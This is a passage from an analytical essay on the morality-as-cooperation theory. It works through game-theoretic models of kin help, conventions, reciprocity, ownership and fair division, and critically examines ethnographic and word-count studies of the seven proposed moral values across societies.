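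Most rows in the table involve more than one feature. Four of the seven concerns come from disputes over resources, so scarcity matters more in this theory than the theory's name suggests.

Sometimes two kinds of cooperation conflict. Curry and colleagues expect people to condemn a cooperative act only when it comes at the expense of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. This is sensible, but defenders of the theory need an independent way to check that the other cooperation is larger, just as they need one to check the condition in a conditional universal.

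### Helping relatives

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene that leads animals to help their relatives can spread. The condition is

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene through shared descent. Biologists measure the costs and benefits in offspring. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

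Suppose a woman gives away food in a famine, and as a result she raises one fewer child and the person she feeds raises three more. If that person is her sister, rb is 1.5, which is more than the one child she loses. If it is her cousin, rb is only 0.375, and a gene for that much generosity towards cousins would die out. Hamilton's rule therefore gives a reason to expect people to feel stronger obligations to closer relatives.

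Curry and colleagues predict that people will approve of helping kin because it produces a mutual benefit. However, the woman in the example does not benefit, since she ends up with fewer children. The benefit is mutual only between copies of a gene. Hamilton's rule can explain why she wants to feed her sister, but not why an unrelated neighbour would blame her for refusing. His blame needs another explanation, which might simply be that he does not want to feed the sister himself.

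### Agreeing on a convention

Suppose two fishers own a net that takes two people to haul. They can go to the north beach or the south beach, but they can't talk beforehand. Each gets a catch worth 1 if they choose the same beach and 0 if they don't. There are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither fisher could do better by changing beaches alone. In one they both go north, and in the other they both go south.

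The philosopher David Lewis analysed such problems in *Convention* (1969). Neither beach is better than the other, but if the fishers met at the north beach yesterday, each has a reason to expect the other there today. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, and they would follow a different one if others did. Driving on the left is one example, and he argued that language is another.

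One equilibrium can also be better for everyone than another. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, give an example that fits two hunters. If both go after large game, each gets 2. If both stay behind, each gets 0. If only one goes, he gets −1 and the one who stays gets 1. There is an equilibrium where both go and another where both stay. Let p be the chance that the other hunter will go. Going is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and staying is worth p. Going is therefore better only if p is more than 1/2. If each hunter thinks the other is unlikely to go, both will stay and get nothing, although both would rather hunt together. Anything that makes them more confident in each other can help, and Curry and colleagues mention traditions, leadership, signals and badges of membership.

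This explains why people might value unity and conformity, but it explains the condemnation of traitors less well. In a coordination problem, nobody gains by acting differently from everyone else. A fisher who goes to the wrong beach loses his own catch, so there is little need for a moral rule against it, though Lewis pointed out that other people rely on a convention and tend to resent anyone who breaks it. But a soldier who sells his army's plans gains while the army loses. That makes betrayal at least partly a social dilemma, and group loyalty harder to separate from reciprocity than it appears in the table.

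### Returning favours

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two farmers can each help with the other's harvest. If both help, each gets 3. If neither helps, each gets 1. If only one helps, he gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each farmer gets more by refusing, whether the other helps (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). So if they meet only once, two self-interested farmers both refuse and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

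Repeated meetings change this. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a strategy called tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last time. Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the same two players meet again. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, a farmer can expect the following totals:

- If he also plays tit-for-tat, he gets 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − w).
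- If he always refuses, he gets 5 once and 1 from then on, which adds up to 5 + w/(1 − w).
- If he alternates between refusing and helping, he gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − w²).

Tit-for-tat does at least as well as always refusing if 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat does at least as well as alternating if 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w²) gives 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. Axelrod proved that if neither alternative does better against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does either. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is therefore stable when the chance of meeting again is at least 2/3, which means the two farmers meet at least three times on average.

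Stable here means that when everyone plays tit-for-tat, a newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better than they do. Tit-for-tat may still never arise, because always refusing is also stable, for any value of w. A single reciprocator among people who always refuse gets 0 at each first meeting and never makes up the loss. Axelrod showed that a small cluster of reciprocators can still get started if they meet one another often enough.

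Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two reciprocating farmers misses a harvest because he is ill, they can end up punishing each other in turn, and average 2.5 per meeting instead of 3. Apology and forgiveness can help here, and Curry and colleagues count both as parts of reciprocity. However, the model only covers pairs. A herder who stops cooperating because one neighbour overgrazes a common pasture also punishes everyone else, so communities that share resources need other arrangements.

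### Fighting, yielding and owning

In 1973 the biologist John Maynard Smith and the theorist George Price asked why animals so often settle disputes without serious injury. In the hawk–dove game, which grew out of their work, two animals meet over a resource and each either fights (hawk) or gives way (dove). Suppose the resource is worth 2 and an injury costs 4. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning the prize or being hurt, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. The payoffs to the animal choosing the row are:

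| | Other fights | Other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1 | 2 |
| Give way | 0 | 1 |

Fighting is better if everyone else gives way, since 2 is more than 1, but giving way is better if everyone else fights, since 0 is more than −1. The population settles where half of the animals fight. A fighter then averages 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and an animal that gives way averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

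Now suppose that in each dispute one animal got there first, and that everyone follows the rule "owner keeps", which means fighting for what you hold and giving way if someone else holds it. If each animal is the owner in half of its disputes, it gets 2 half the time and 0 half the time. Its average is 1, twice as much as before, because nobody gets hurt. The rule is also stable, because an animal that breaks it does worse. An animal that always fights gets 2 when it is the owner and −1 when it is not, and an animal that always gives way gets 1 when it is the owner, since it shares, and 0 when it is not. Both average 0.5.

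The reverse rule, "newcomer takes", gives the same payoffs, so it can also be stable. Maynard Smith cited a possible example in *Oecobius civitas*, a Mexican spider. A spider that loses its hiding place runs into another's, and the occupant leaves to find a new one. Both rules avoid fights by using a difference that both animals can see. Few people would want to live under the reverse rule, because they would have little reason to build a house that the next visitor could take. "Owner keeps" encourages building, but the simple game leaves out this advantage because it assumes that resources already exist.

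The model also shows when respect for ownership should break down. If the resource is worth 6 and an injury still subtracts 4, two fighters average 1 each. In a population that follows "owner keeps", everyone averages 3, but an animal that always fights gets 6 as the owner and 1 as the newcomer, for an average of 3.5. Always fighting is the better strategy whenever the resource is worth more than an injury subtracts. The claim that property is a conditional universal therefore has a specific condition, which anthropologists could in principle check without first asking people what they think of theft. For example, the model predicts that starving people will respect ownership less.

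Curry and colleagues derive bravery and deference from a related solution. If both parties can tell who would win a fight, the weaker can give way so that neither is injured. Yielding gets the weaker party 0 instead of −4. But under "owner keeps" everyone is sometimes the owner, whereas a weak person who always yields to the strong always gets 0. The model gives him a reason to defer, but it is much less clear why he or anyone watching should admire the stronger man for having frightened him.

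One problem is that people usually praise bravery in someone who risks himself to protect others, which is closer to helping the group than to winning a contest. One bravery item in Curry and colleagues' questionnaire is "Courage in the face of adversity is the most admirable trait", and a person could agree with it while thinking of a cancer patient.

### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), asked why people so often divide things equally. He used a game in which two players each demand a share of a cake. If their demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Equal shares are an equilibrium, but so is any other division that uses up the cake, such as 90% and 10%, so self-interest alone does not single out the fair division.

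Skyrms simulated populations in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. He used a cake of ten slices and started 10,000 populations with random mixtures of demands. In about 62% of them, everyone eventually demanded half the cake. Most of the others ended up as a mixture of people who demanded four slices and people who demanded six.

A smaller example shows how an unequal population can persist. Suppose the cake has six slices, and half the population is modest and demands two while the other half is greedy and demands four. The modest always get two. The greedy get four when they meet a modest player and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average two. A fair-minded newcomer who demands three gets three from the modest and nothing from the greedy, which averages only 1.5. The newcomer does worse than everyone else, even though everyone would get three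 slices if they all demanded three.

Skyrms found that correlated pairing, in which people meet others with the same strategy more often than chance would allow, can change the outcome. Suppose people in the six-slice example meet their own type with an extra probability e, and otherwise meet others at random. For the greedy to do as well as the modest, they must still meet a modest player half the time. The newcomers who demand three also meet modest players half the time, but they now meet each other with probability e, and so average 1.5 + 3e. This exceeds two slices if e is more than 1/6. A fairly small amount of correlation is therefore enough for fair division to spread. (If greedy people are good at finding modest ones, pairing helps the greedy instead.)

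These players are all equally strong, and Curry and colleagues expect equal shares only between equals. They describe the solution to a bargaining problem as a division in proportion to bargaining power. A landlord who can wait a year for a deal has much more power than a tenant who can't wait a week. If the tenant settles for a tenth of the harvest, most people would hesitate to call this fair, even though it avoids a fight. So the theory needs either a different solution or an explanation of why people judge fairness as if the parties were equals.

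### What if everyone did the same?

The models so far give people fixed strategies. Economists more often assume that people have preferences and choose accordingly, so they ask which preferences would evolve. The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, concluded that when people cannot see one another's preferences, evolution favours a mixture of selfishness and a particular kind of morality. In a game between two people, someone with these preferences values an action at

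(1 − κ) × (own payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other person did the same)

where κ (kappa) is the degree of morality, from 0 to 1. At 0 the person is purely selfish. At 1 she follows a rule like Immanuel Kant's and does whatever would be best if everyone did it. In between, as *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) puts it for larger groups, she acts as if each other person might switch to her strategy with probability κ.

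If one of the two farmers expects the other to help, helping is worth 3 to her and refusing is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, because she would get only 1 if both refused. Helping is at least as good as refusing if κ is 1/2 or more. If she expects the other farmer to refuse and κ is 1/2, helping is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and refusing is worth 1, so she still helps. This is very different from tit-for-tat, because she isn't rewarding anybody.

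The degree of morality that evolves equals the index of assortativity, which measures how much more likely people are to meet their own type than they would be by chance. The index plays the same role as e in the cake example. For two siblings who inherit their preferences from the same parents, it is 1/2, the same as Hamilton's relatedness. If people meet at random, it is 0, and, as *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out, evolution then leaves only selfish people.

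Alger and Weibull's result therefore explains moral preferences by who meets whom, a pattern the model takes as given. According to Avataneo and colleagues, Newton showed in 2017 that the result does not hold if assortativity can itself evolve. They also cite 2020 work by Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, which found that ordinary altruism can do at least as well as this Kantian morality in some versions of the model.

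*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models people who are free to choose their partners by visible labels. When preferences are hidden, people in every stable outcome pair only with others who carry the same label. Assortative matching could plausibly arise this way, though the label could be a village, a religion or an accent. The resulting morality may seem generous to members of the group but less so to outsiders.

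### How strong a moral motive can be

The main model of Avataneo and colleagues reverses Alger and Weibull's assumptions. People meet at random but can see one another's moral principles. A principle adds a bonus to certain outcomes when a person decides what to do, but only the payoffs without the bonus determine evolutionary success. The researchers modeled each of the five original moral foundations mathematically and asked which are stable.

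In the farmers' game, a stable principle has to give some bonus for helping a person who helps. Refusing such a person yields 5 and helping him yields 3, so the bonus must be at least 2. Suppose it is 3, which makes helping a helper worth 6. A newcomer arrives who helps only 60% of the time. Helping him is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to a resident, and refusing is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, so the residents keep helping. The newcomer then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, while residents get 3 from one another, so people like him will spread. The stable bonus is exactly 2, which is enough for residents to help each other but too little for them to help anyone less reliable.

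The researchers call it "moral overdrive" when a moral motive could grow without limit and remain stable. They prove that this is impossible under any principle that improves on the best result selfish players could reach. A society that never retaliates loses out to people who exploit it.

The answer of exactly 2 depends on people reading each other's morals perfectly. The researchers also considered partners who usually, but not always, see each other's principles. In one of their two versions of this case, no preferences are stable in the prisoner's dilemma. So the model gives good reason to expect limits on self-sacrifice, but little reason to trust the exact figure.

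The paper also gives only partial support to moral foundations theory. The five principles can produce nearly all the stable behaviour in these games, but so can two of them, either fairness and sanctity or care and loyalty. This fits the idea that people have several moral concerns, but gives no particular reason to think there are five. Some of the mathematical definitions of the principles are also a stretch, as the researchers partly concede. They define "sanctity" as doing what would be best if both players did it, whatever the other player does. To test a prediction about sanctity with survey data, they measure how far people rank things like democracy and free speech above low prices and law and order. Scores are higher in more market-oriented countries, but someone can score highly without caring about chastity.

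### Too many stable arrangements

A strategy can be stable without being good for anyone in particular. Avataneo and colleagues emphasise that moral principles in their model are stable because they are no handicap in competition, not because they improve society. The problem is worse in repeated games, where almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium if the players are likely enough to meet again and each gets more than he could guarantee himself alone. This follows from a family of results known as the folk theorem.

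Suppose one of the two farmers is a landowner and the other is a tenant. The tenant helps at every harvest, but the landowner helps only every other year. The tenant gets 3 in years when the landowner helps and 0 in the other years, averaging 1.5, while the landowner averages 4. If either of them breaks this pattern, neither ever helps again, and each gets 1 a year. If the chance of another harvest together is always 0.9, the tenant still does better by keeping to the pattern. In a year when the landowner helps, the tenant can expect a total of about 15.8 if he keeps to it. If he refuses to help, he can expect about 14, with 5 that year and about 9 over the rest. In a year when the landowner doesn't help, the tenant can expect about 14.2 if he helps and 10 if he refuses.

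The arrangement solves a cooperation problem, since both farmers do better than they would without any help, but it is also exploitation. Tit-for-tat is stable at the same chance of the farmers meeting again, so we cannot predict from the game which of the two a society will have or which it will call just. To explain why people in different societies favour reciprocity, we need to add something that selects among equilibria, such as correlated pairing, competition between groups or the ability to leave a bad partner.

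A stable strategy also differs from a moral judgement. The spider that leaves its hole to a newcomer follows a rule, but other spiders do not praise it for doing so. Most of these models describe how the parties to a dispute behave, whereas moral judgements often come from people who are not involved. Curry and colleagues suggest that people judge others to choose whom to cooperate with, to warn friends about cheats, to improve their own reputations and to recruit allies against an offender.

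The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban have a rival explanation, which also uses a coordination problem. They argue that bystanders to a quarrel do best by all taking the same side, because a quarrel with evenly matched sides is costly for everyone. Moral rules tell them which side to take. Many different rules could do this job, including rules that have nothing to do with cooperation. DeScioli accepts that theories of cooperation explain why people care for their children, trade favours and respect property, so the disagreement is about why they condemn those who don't. If he and Kurzban are right, one can explain the behaviour in all seven rows of the table without having explained morality. (Whether models like these are about morality at all is a larger question.)

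### Seven domains against five foundations

Curry and colleagues use these games to criticise moral foundations theory, which they say omits family, reciprocity, bravery and property. The theory does include foundations for care and purity, but they say neither corresponds to a particular type of cooperation. On care, they argue that people don't judge harm in isolation. People often condemn murder and approve of punishment, although both harm someone, which makes more sense if people consider whether the harm breaks a cooperative rule or enforces one. On purity, they suggest that people moralise disgusting behaviour only when it affects others, as coughing over someone does and avoiding rotten fruit does not.

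They also object that the founders of moral foundations theory did not derive their list from any theory of cooperation. The founders themselves have called the original list somewhat "arbitrary". Deriving a list from game theory is an improvement in principle, but it still leaves many choices open. For example, bravery and deference get separate rows even though they are two sides of the same contest, while favours between two people and the use of common pastures share one.

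The seven-part structure therefore needs its own test. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa predicted that people would consider all seven types of cooperation morally relevant, and that the strength of each concern would vary independently of the others. They wrote 154 questionnaire items, gave them to 1,392 adults in the United Kingdom, and kept 42. Like the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the final version has one part on relevance and one on agreement, each with three items per concern.

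Average relevance ratings for the seven concerns ranged from 54 out of 100 for deference to 67 for family. Factor analysis found the predicted seven factors in both parts. This is limited support for the prediction, because the researchers had used the same answers to choose the 42 items, partly for how well each correlated with others on the same concern. In a better test, with a new sample of 469 adults in the United States, the relevance items again produced seven factors, but the agreement items produced five.

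In the American answers, group loyalty merged with reciprocity, and bravery merged with deference. The seven factors reappeared when the researchers set the software to extract exactly seven. But both mergers make sense given the games, since betraying a group is often a social dilemma, and bravery and deference belong to the same contest. In both countries, the seven-factor model of the agreement items also fell below the usual minimum for the comparative fit index.

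The abstract of *Mapping morality with a compass* states that the results support the seven-factor model. That is fair for the relevance items but too strong for the questionnaire as a whole. The property items are a particular weakness, because people's answers about property in the two parts were hardly related. The older Moral Foundations Questionnaire did worse on the same tests, and its five factors did not emerge in either country. (The study came too early to include MFQ-2.)

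Contrary to the predictions of morality-as-cooperation, respondents in both countries rated the purity considerations in the older questionnaire as morally relevant. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that this "remains to be explained". The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab* now lists purity, sympathy, honesty and liberty among the values the theory has yet to explain. Its researchers are asking whether these are types of cooperation not yet identified, or whether there is more to morality than cooperation.

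## Moral values in the ethnographic record

Morality-as-cooperation predicts that people will consider each of the seven types of cooperation morally good wherever the problem it solves arises. Answers from British and American adults cannot test this prediction for all cultures. In a 2019 study, Curry and colleagues checked it against anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, including the Copper Inuit, the Maasai and the Highland Scots.

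### The archive and the coding rules

The Human Relations Area Files are an archive of thousands of ethnographies from hundreds of societies. Anthropologists have indexed the texts paragraph by paragraph, so a researcher can find every passage filed under "Ethics" for the Tikopia of the Pacific. The 60 societies are a stratified random sample of the well-documented societies in the archive, spread over six regions. To be eligible, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had to have stayed there for more than a year.

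Curry and colleagues first collected every paragraph indexed under "Ethics" or "Norms", then searched the whole archive with keywords. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. The oldest source dates from 1704, and half appeared in 1967 or earlier.

Coders judged whether each paragraph presented each of the seven behaviours as morally good, morally bad or neither, a rating called moral valence. They made 24,220 of these judgements. They counted words such as "virtuous" or "duty" as evidence of a positive valence, along with signs that people condemned the opposite behaviour.

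Some categories were much wider than others. Helping family included avenging dead relatives as well as caring for frail ones, and reciprocity included revenge as well as returning favours. Fairness was narrow, because coders looked for cases where dividing something settled or prevented a quarrel and did not count sharing in general. The property rule was that people should not steal, "from your group at least".

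### One exception in 962

The coders found 962 observations of moral valence in 761 paragraphs, and 961 of them were positive. The table gives the results for each value. Its last column gives kappa, a measure of how well an outside coder initially agreed with the researchers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Value | Approving paragraphs | Societies (of 60) | Share of societies | Initial agreement (kappa) |
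|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 218 | 54 | 90% | .75 |
| Family | 214 | 47 | 78% | .52 |
| Group loyalty | 127 | 44 | 73% | .47 |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 43 | 72% | .66 |
| Deference | 133 | 35 | 58% | .56 |
| Bravery | 101 | 32 | 53% | .65 |
| Fairness | 17 | 9 | 15% | .14 |

The exception comes from Chuuk, in Micronesia. According to a 1977 ethnography, people there admired open theft because it showed that the thief was dominant and not intimidated by others. According to seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk value respect for property, so Curry and colleagues don't treat them as a society that condemns such respect. They suggest that one cooperative value, the display of strength, had overridden another, respect for property.

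That reading is plausible, but with seven values to choose from, a defender of the theory can usually find one that the behaviour in an awkward case promotes. The theory predicts that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with some larger cooperation, and it isn't obvious why frightening one's neighbours counts as larger cooperation than leaving their belongings alone.

Eighteen other passages described a conflict between two of the values, and in half of these the conflict was between family and group. Curry and colleagues did not count any of the eighteen as negative, because the passages did not present one side as good and the other as bad.

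### How much depended on the coders

Two of the three coders also wrote the study. They coded all 3,460 paragraphs and picked out 1,426 with relevant material. The outside coder, who did not know the hypothesis, read only these. If both authors had overlooked a paragraph in which people condemned loyalty, the outside coder would not have seen it.

Initial agreement was moderate overall (kappa = .58). It was poor for fairness, even though the two sets of codes matched on 1,241 of the 1,426 paragraphs (87%). In almost all of these matches, fairness was coded as absent. Because fairness was rarely coded as present in either set, about 85% of paragraphs would have matched by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining 15 percentage points that the actual agreement covered, which was about 2 points.

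The disagreement was mostly about sharing. Both sides found fairness in 22 paragraphs, the authors alone found it in 37 more, and the outside coder, who had counted sharing of any kind, found it in another 148. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything, and ended up with 17 paragraphs, fewer than the 22 they had agreed on at the start. So the 15% for fairness is mainly the result of a strict definition. Curry and colleagues report "ample praise" for sharing in the record, but they left it out because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with kin, friends or anyone at all.

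In defence of the main result, the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph contained moral approval, never about whether it expressed approval or condemnation. Stricter coders would have counted fewer than 961 cases of approval, but might not have found a second exception.

A bigger problem is the vocabulary. The instructions told coders that the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" was enough to count as approval. But a visiting official could write that property rights in a district were confused without having any idea what the inhabitants thought of them. Many of the search terms that Curry and colleagues used also carry a verdict of their own. They include "brave", "hero" and "loyalty", which are words of praise, and "coward", "betray" and "thief", which condemn people for failing to cooperate. An ethnographer who lived among people who despised risk-taking would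 probably describe their daredevils as reckless, and a coder looking for bravery might pass over the paragraph. (The list also includes "nepotism", a word for helping kin when one shouldn't, so the researchers did not search only for good news.)

Passages about ethics can show which of two opposite views people take, but they are a poor place to look for indifference. If people in some society had no moral view of bravery, an ethnographer would have had little reason to discuss it under the heading of ethics. The coders also had no category for indifference. When a reviewer asked about this, Curry and colleagues replied that they would have noticed any case of explicit indifference and had seen none.

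### Silence and condemnation

The coders found approval in 264 of the 420 combinations of seven values and 60 societies, and nothing in the other 156. They found all seven values in only two societies, the Libyan Bedouin and the Hokkien of Taiwan. They found one each in the Somali and the Khasi of India.

The study did not observe approval of any of the seven behaviours in every society. It gives much better support to the weaker claim that no society condemns them, because approval is more likely than condemnation to go unrecorded. An ethnographer could easily spend a year among people who think it good to feed one's mother and never write it down, but would probably write about it at length if those people thought it wicked. A gap in the record is therefore very weak evidence that a society does not approve of a behaviour, but reasonable evidence that it does not condemn it.

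An older survey of ten foraging societies by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, which Curry and colleagues summarise, has the same kind of gap. It found disapproval of stealing in all ten but of cheating in only five, though people in the other five probably minded being cheated too.

Curry and colleagues similarly argue that "much" of the variation between societies comes from uneven coverage, because they found more values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. But that correlation, .43, accounts for only about 18% of the variation. Better coverage would surely have filled some of the 156 gaps, but nobody knows how many.

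The evidence that no society condemns a value is also much stronger for some values than for others. If 5% of the world's societies thought it wrong to respect property, a random sample of 54 would still include none of them about 6% of the time, so the study makes a figure much above 5% unlikely. For fairness, the study has only nine societies. Even if a quarter of all societies condemned dividing disputed goods, a random sample of nine would include none of them about 7.5% of the time. A society that condemned it would be surprising, but nine cases alone do little to rule one out.

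The study's abstract also states that the values appear "with equal frequency across all regions". The statistical tests found no significant differences between regions, but each region had roughly ten societies, so the tests could have missed fairly large differences.

Curry has put the result more strongly in public than the study does. A World Economic Forum article (2019) quotes him as saying that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". The study calls the seven behaviours "plausible candidates" for universal moral rules, which describes the data much better.

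### Utilitarians and anarchists

Besides the anarchists and the imagined society with no respect for prior possession, Bloom mentioned utilitarian friends who argue that kinship has no special moral weight. He asked whether such views are a problem for the theory or whether its defenders can put them aside.

Curry and colleagues replied that they had designed their survey to find such cases. Since they found none, they regard these beliefs as outliers that do not represent humanity as a whole. They offered several possible explanations, all phrased as questions:

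- These people may be the tail ends of a normal spread of moral beliefs.
- They may not face the problem in question, as when someone has few family commitments.
- They may be trying out new morals that will fail because they are not stable solutions.
- They may see a conflict with some more valuable form of cooperation.

The reply about the survey is weak because the survey's unit of analysis is the society, and ethnographers mostly describe what a people as a whole believes. A village with three utilitarians would have been recorded as one that values kin. The survey could have found dissenters only if they were the majority or had caught an ethnographer's attention.

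Some of the explanations can be tested. If the second is right, people who reject special duties to kin should have fewer relatives depending on them than their neighbours do. If the third is right, communities without deference should break up sooner than similar communities with it. The fourth is the least useful, because a utilitarian will always say that he neglects his cousin for a greater good, and his view would then count as confirmation of the theory.

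The theory is still falsifiable. A society would refute it if its members often fought over goods, generally condemned anyone who respected a prior claim, and gained no other cooperation from condemning them. Bloom and other commentators pointed out that finding moral rules unrelated to cooperation would also refute it.

### Counting words in 256 societies

Hand-coding is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies. They made lists of words for the virtues and vices that belong to each of the seven values. "Give-and-take" counts towards reciprocity, for example, and "bandit" towards property. They started with their own ideas and those of five colleagues, then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words. They had to supervise the process because WordNet's suggestions for "member" included many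 synonyms for "penis", and another step turned "strike break" into "strike breakfast".

The program then calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that came from each list. It processed 9,653 paragraphs indexed under "Ethics", about 1.6 million words. On average, 0.92% of the words came from the family list and 0.04% from the fairness list. The lists differ in length and in how common their words are, so these averages do not show that people care more about family than fairness. It only makes sense to compare societies or regions on the same value.

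To validate the method, Alfano and colleagues compared its results with the earlier hand-coding of 2,436 paragraphs. Each list predicted its own value better than the other six lists did, which is encouraging. They also report that the program was right about 80% of the time on whether a value was present. For family values, however, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 94% of the time, because human coders had found these values in only 138 paragraphs. The program found 110 of those but also flagged 469 paragraphs where the coders had found none, so about four in five of its positive results were wrong.

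Always answering "no" would find nothing, and kappa corrects for this. The program's kappa was .25 for family, the highest of the seven values, and .08 for fairness. The researchers acknowledge that agreement was only slight to fair and that the program overestimates how common the values are, yet they write in the abstract that they "successfully validate" it. The next table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

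| Value | Hand-coding, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Heroism | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Part of the gap for heroism arises because the coders looked only for bravery, while the program also counted generosity. Alfano and colleagues reason that the program overcounts by about the same amount everywhere, so the values must be about as common in the 196 new societies as in the original 60. But the program's figures for the new societies are lower for all seven values. Scaling them down in proportion would put reciprocity at about 56% of the new societies, compared with 72% of the original ones. The new societies have slightly fewer paragraphs each, which may explain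 some of the difference.

The study's main contribution is its evidence about variation. Words for heroism made up 0.91% of the text on European societies and 0.27% on North American ones, the largest regional contrast relative to the spread within regions. Heroism words were more common in the text on herding peoples (0.78%) than on peoples with any other way of making a living. But the figure for peoples who combine herding with farming was only 0.34%, among the lowest, which weakens the explanation that herders need a reputation for courage because their animals are easy to steal. Words for family were most common for intensive farmers, at 1.26%, and least common for peoples who live mainly by hunting and gathering, at 0.54%.

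The oddest pattern was in property words, which were rarest in commercial economies, at 0.04%, compared with at least 0.15% for every other way of life. Perhaps people moralise less about theft when they can call the police, or perhaps ethnographers of commercial economies discuss theft under law, which this search did not cover.

All these differences are small, and region never accounts for more than about 6% of the variation between paragraphs. The tests also treat paragraphs as independent, although about seven come from each document, so a few authors who often mention honour could shift the figure for a whole region. Alfano and colleagues detected regional variation but did not test whether it follows the cooperation problems people face, as the theory predicts.

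Counting words cannot show whether a text calls something good or bad either. The program would give the same score to "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad". Alfano and colleagues mention a Gospel passage that is full of family words, but in which Jesus says he has come to set a man against his father. The words are also almost always those of an English-speaking writer, so the method measures moral beliefs only as an ethnographer has interpreted and described them.

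### Admired thieves and ungrateful friends

Some of the ethnographic paragraphs describe specific concerns about property and fairness. Among the Orokaiva of Oceania, a single word covers prohibitions on stealing a man's vegetables, taking over his fishing rights and taking his dog out to hunt. People in one Greek village drew lots to divide things because they assumed that not even a brother would be fair when his own interests were involved. They evidently cared about fairness even though they didn't trust each other to be fair.

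Chuuk was not the only society that approved of some thefts. The Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and on the island of Wogeo relatives laughed when boys raided another village's gardens. The victims in these two cases were outsiders, which fits Locke's observation that societies neglect their own rules in dealing with each other. But Pashtun children in northern Pakistan learned to steal from other houses and from each other, and adults regarded success as a sign of self-reliance. Among the Sarakatsani, Greek herders, even the victims admired an animal thief who got away with it, though the ethnographer adds that this did not make the theft lawful. On balance, these cases qualify the concern for property without showing that anyone lacks it, since people can admire a thief's nerve and still want their property back.

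Alfano and colleagues say that all their apparent counterexamples seem to involve competition between the seven values. That fits the thieves, but it is a stretch for two other cases. An ethnographer of the !Kung San, foragers in southern Africa, reports that they attached no value to fighting and had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and that their heroes were healers. The passage mentions no rival value that overrode bravery. The !Kung may have admired courage of other kinds, but this looks like the explicit indifference that the earlier coders had not found. (The !Kung were not among the 60 societies.)

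The other case is the Navajo, about whom two ethnographers disagree. One reports that the Navajo think every debt must be repaid, and would hate to accept a favour from a non-relative without giving something back. The other reports that they have no idea of a moral obligation to reciprocate, and that nothing is owed in return for help. A man once told him, "Thanks, you can do it again some day." The two may be describing different relationships, since the first makes an exception for close kin. Still, a researcher who found only one of these books would have recorded either a firm norm of reciprocity or none at all.

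Neither case threatens the claim that no society condemns these behaviours. They do make it less likely that every society approves of all seven.

### Asking people what makes someone good

Researchers can avoid the ethnographer's vocabulary by asking people themselves. *The cognitive and cultural foundations of moral behavior* compared what people say about good and bad character with how they play an economic game. Its 643 participants came from eight places, including Hadza camps in Tanzania, villages on Tanna in Vanuatu, and Kyzyl, a city in the Tyva Republic. Interviewers asked them to list, in their own words, up to five behaviours that make someone good and up to five that make someone bad.

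The researchers scored each answer by how early it came. In a list of five, the first answer scores 1, the second 0.8 and the last 0.2. Averaging over everyone, with 0 for those who did not mention it, gives an item's salience. Apart from answers that repeated the question, such as having a "good heart", these were the most salient items for a good person:

| Item | People who listed it (of 643) | Salience |
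|---|---|---|
| Generous, shares | 178 | .18 |
| Helpful | 183 | .17 |
| Honest | 129 | .14 |
| Respectful | 144 | .13 |
| Loving | 113 | .11 |
| Kind | 88 | .10 |

The 60-society study left out generosity, the most salient item, as too vague to code. The 256-society study treats it as part of heroism, while the free-list researchers assigned it to reciprocity. They also put respectfulness under group loyalty, although it seems closer to deference. Their conclusion that fairness and reciprocity are prominent in people's ideas of a good person depends on counting generosity and helpfulness as reciprocity. Sharing without expecting anything back might belong in a different category.

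Honesty, love and kindness do not clearly fit any of the seven types of cooperation. Bravery and respect for property are not in the table, but the absence of respect for property means little, since few people would praise someone for not stealing.

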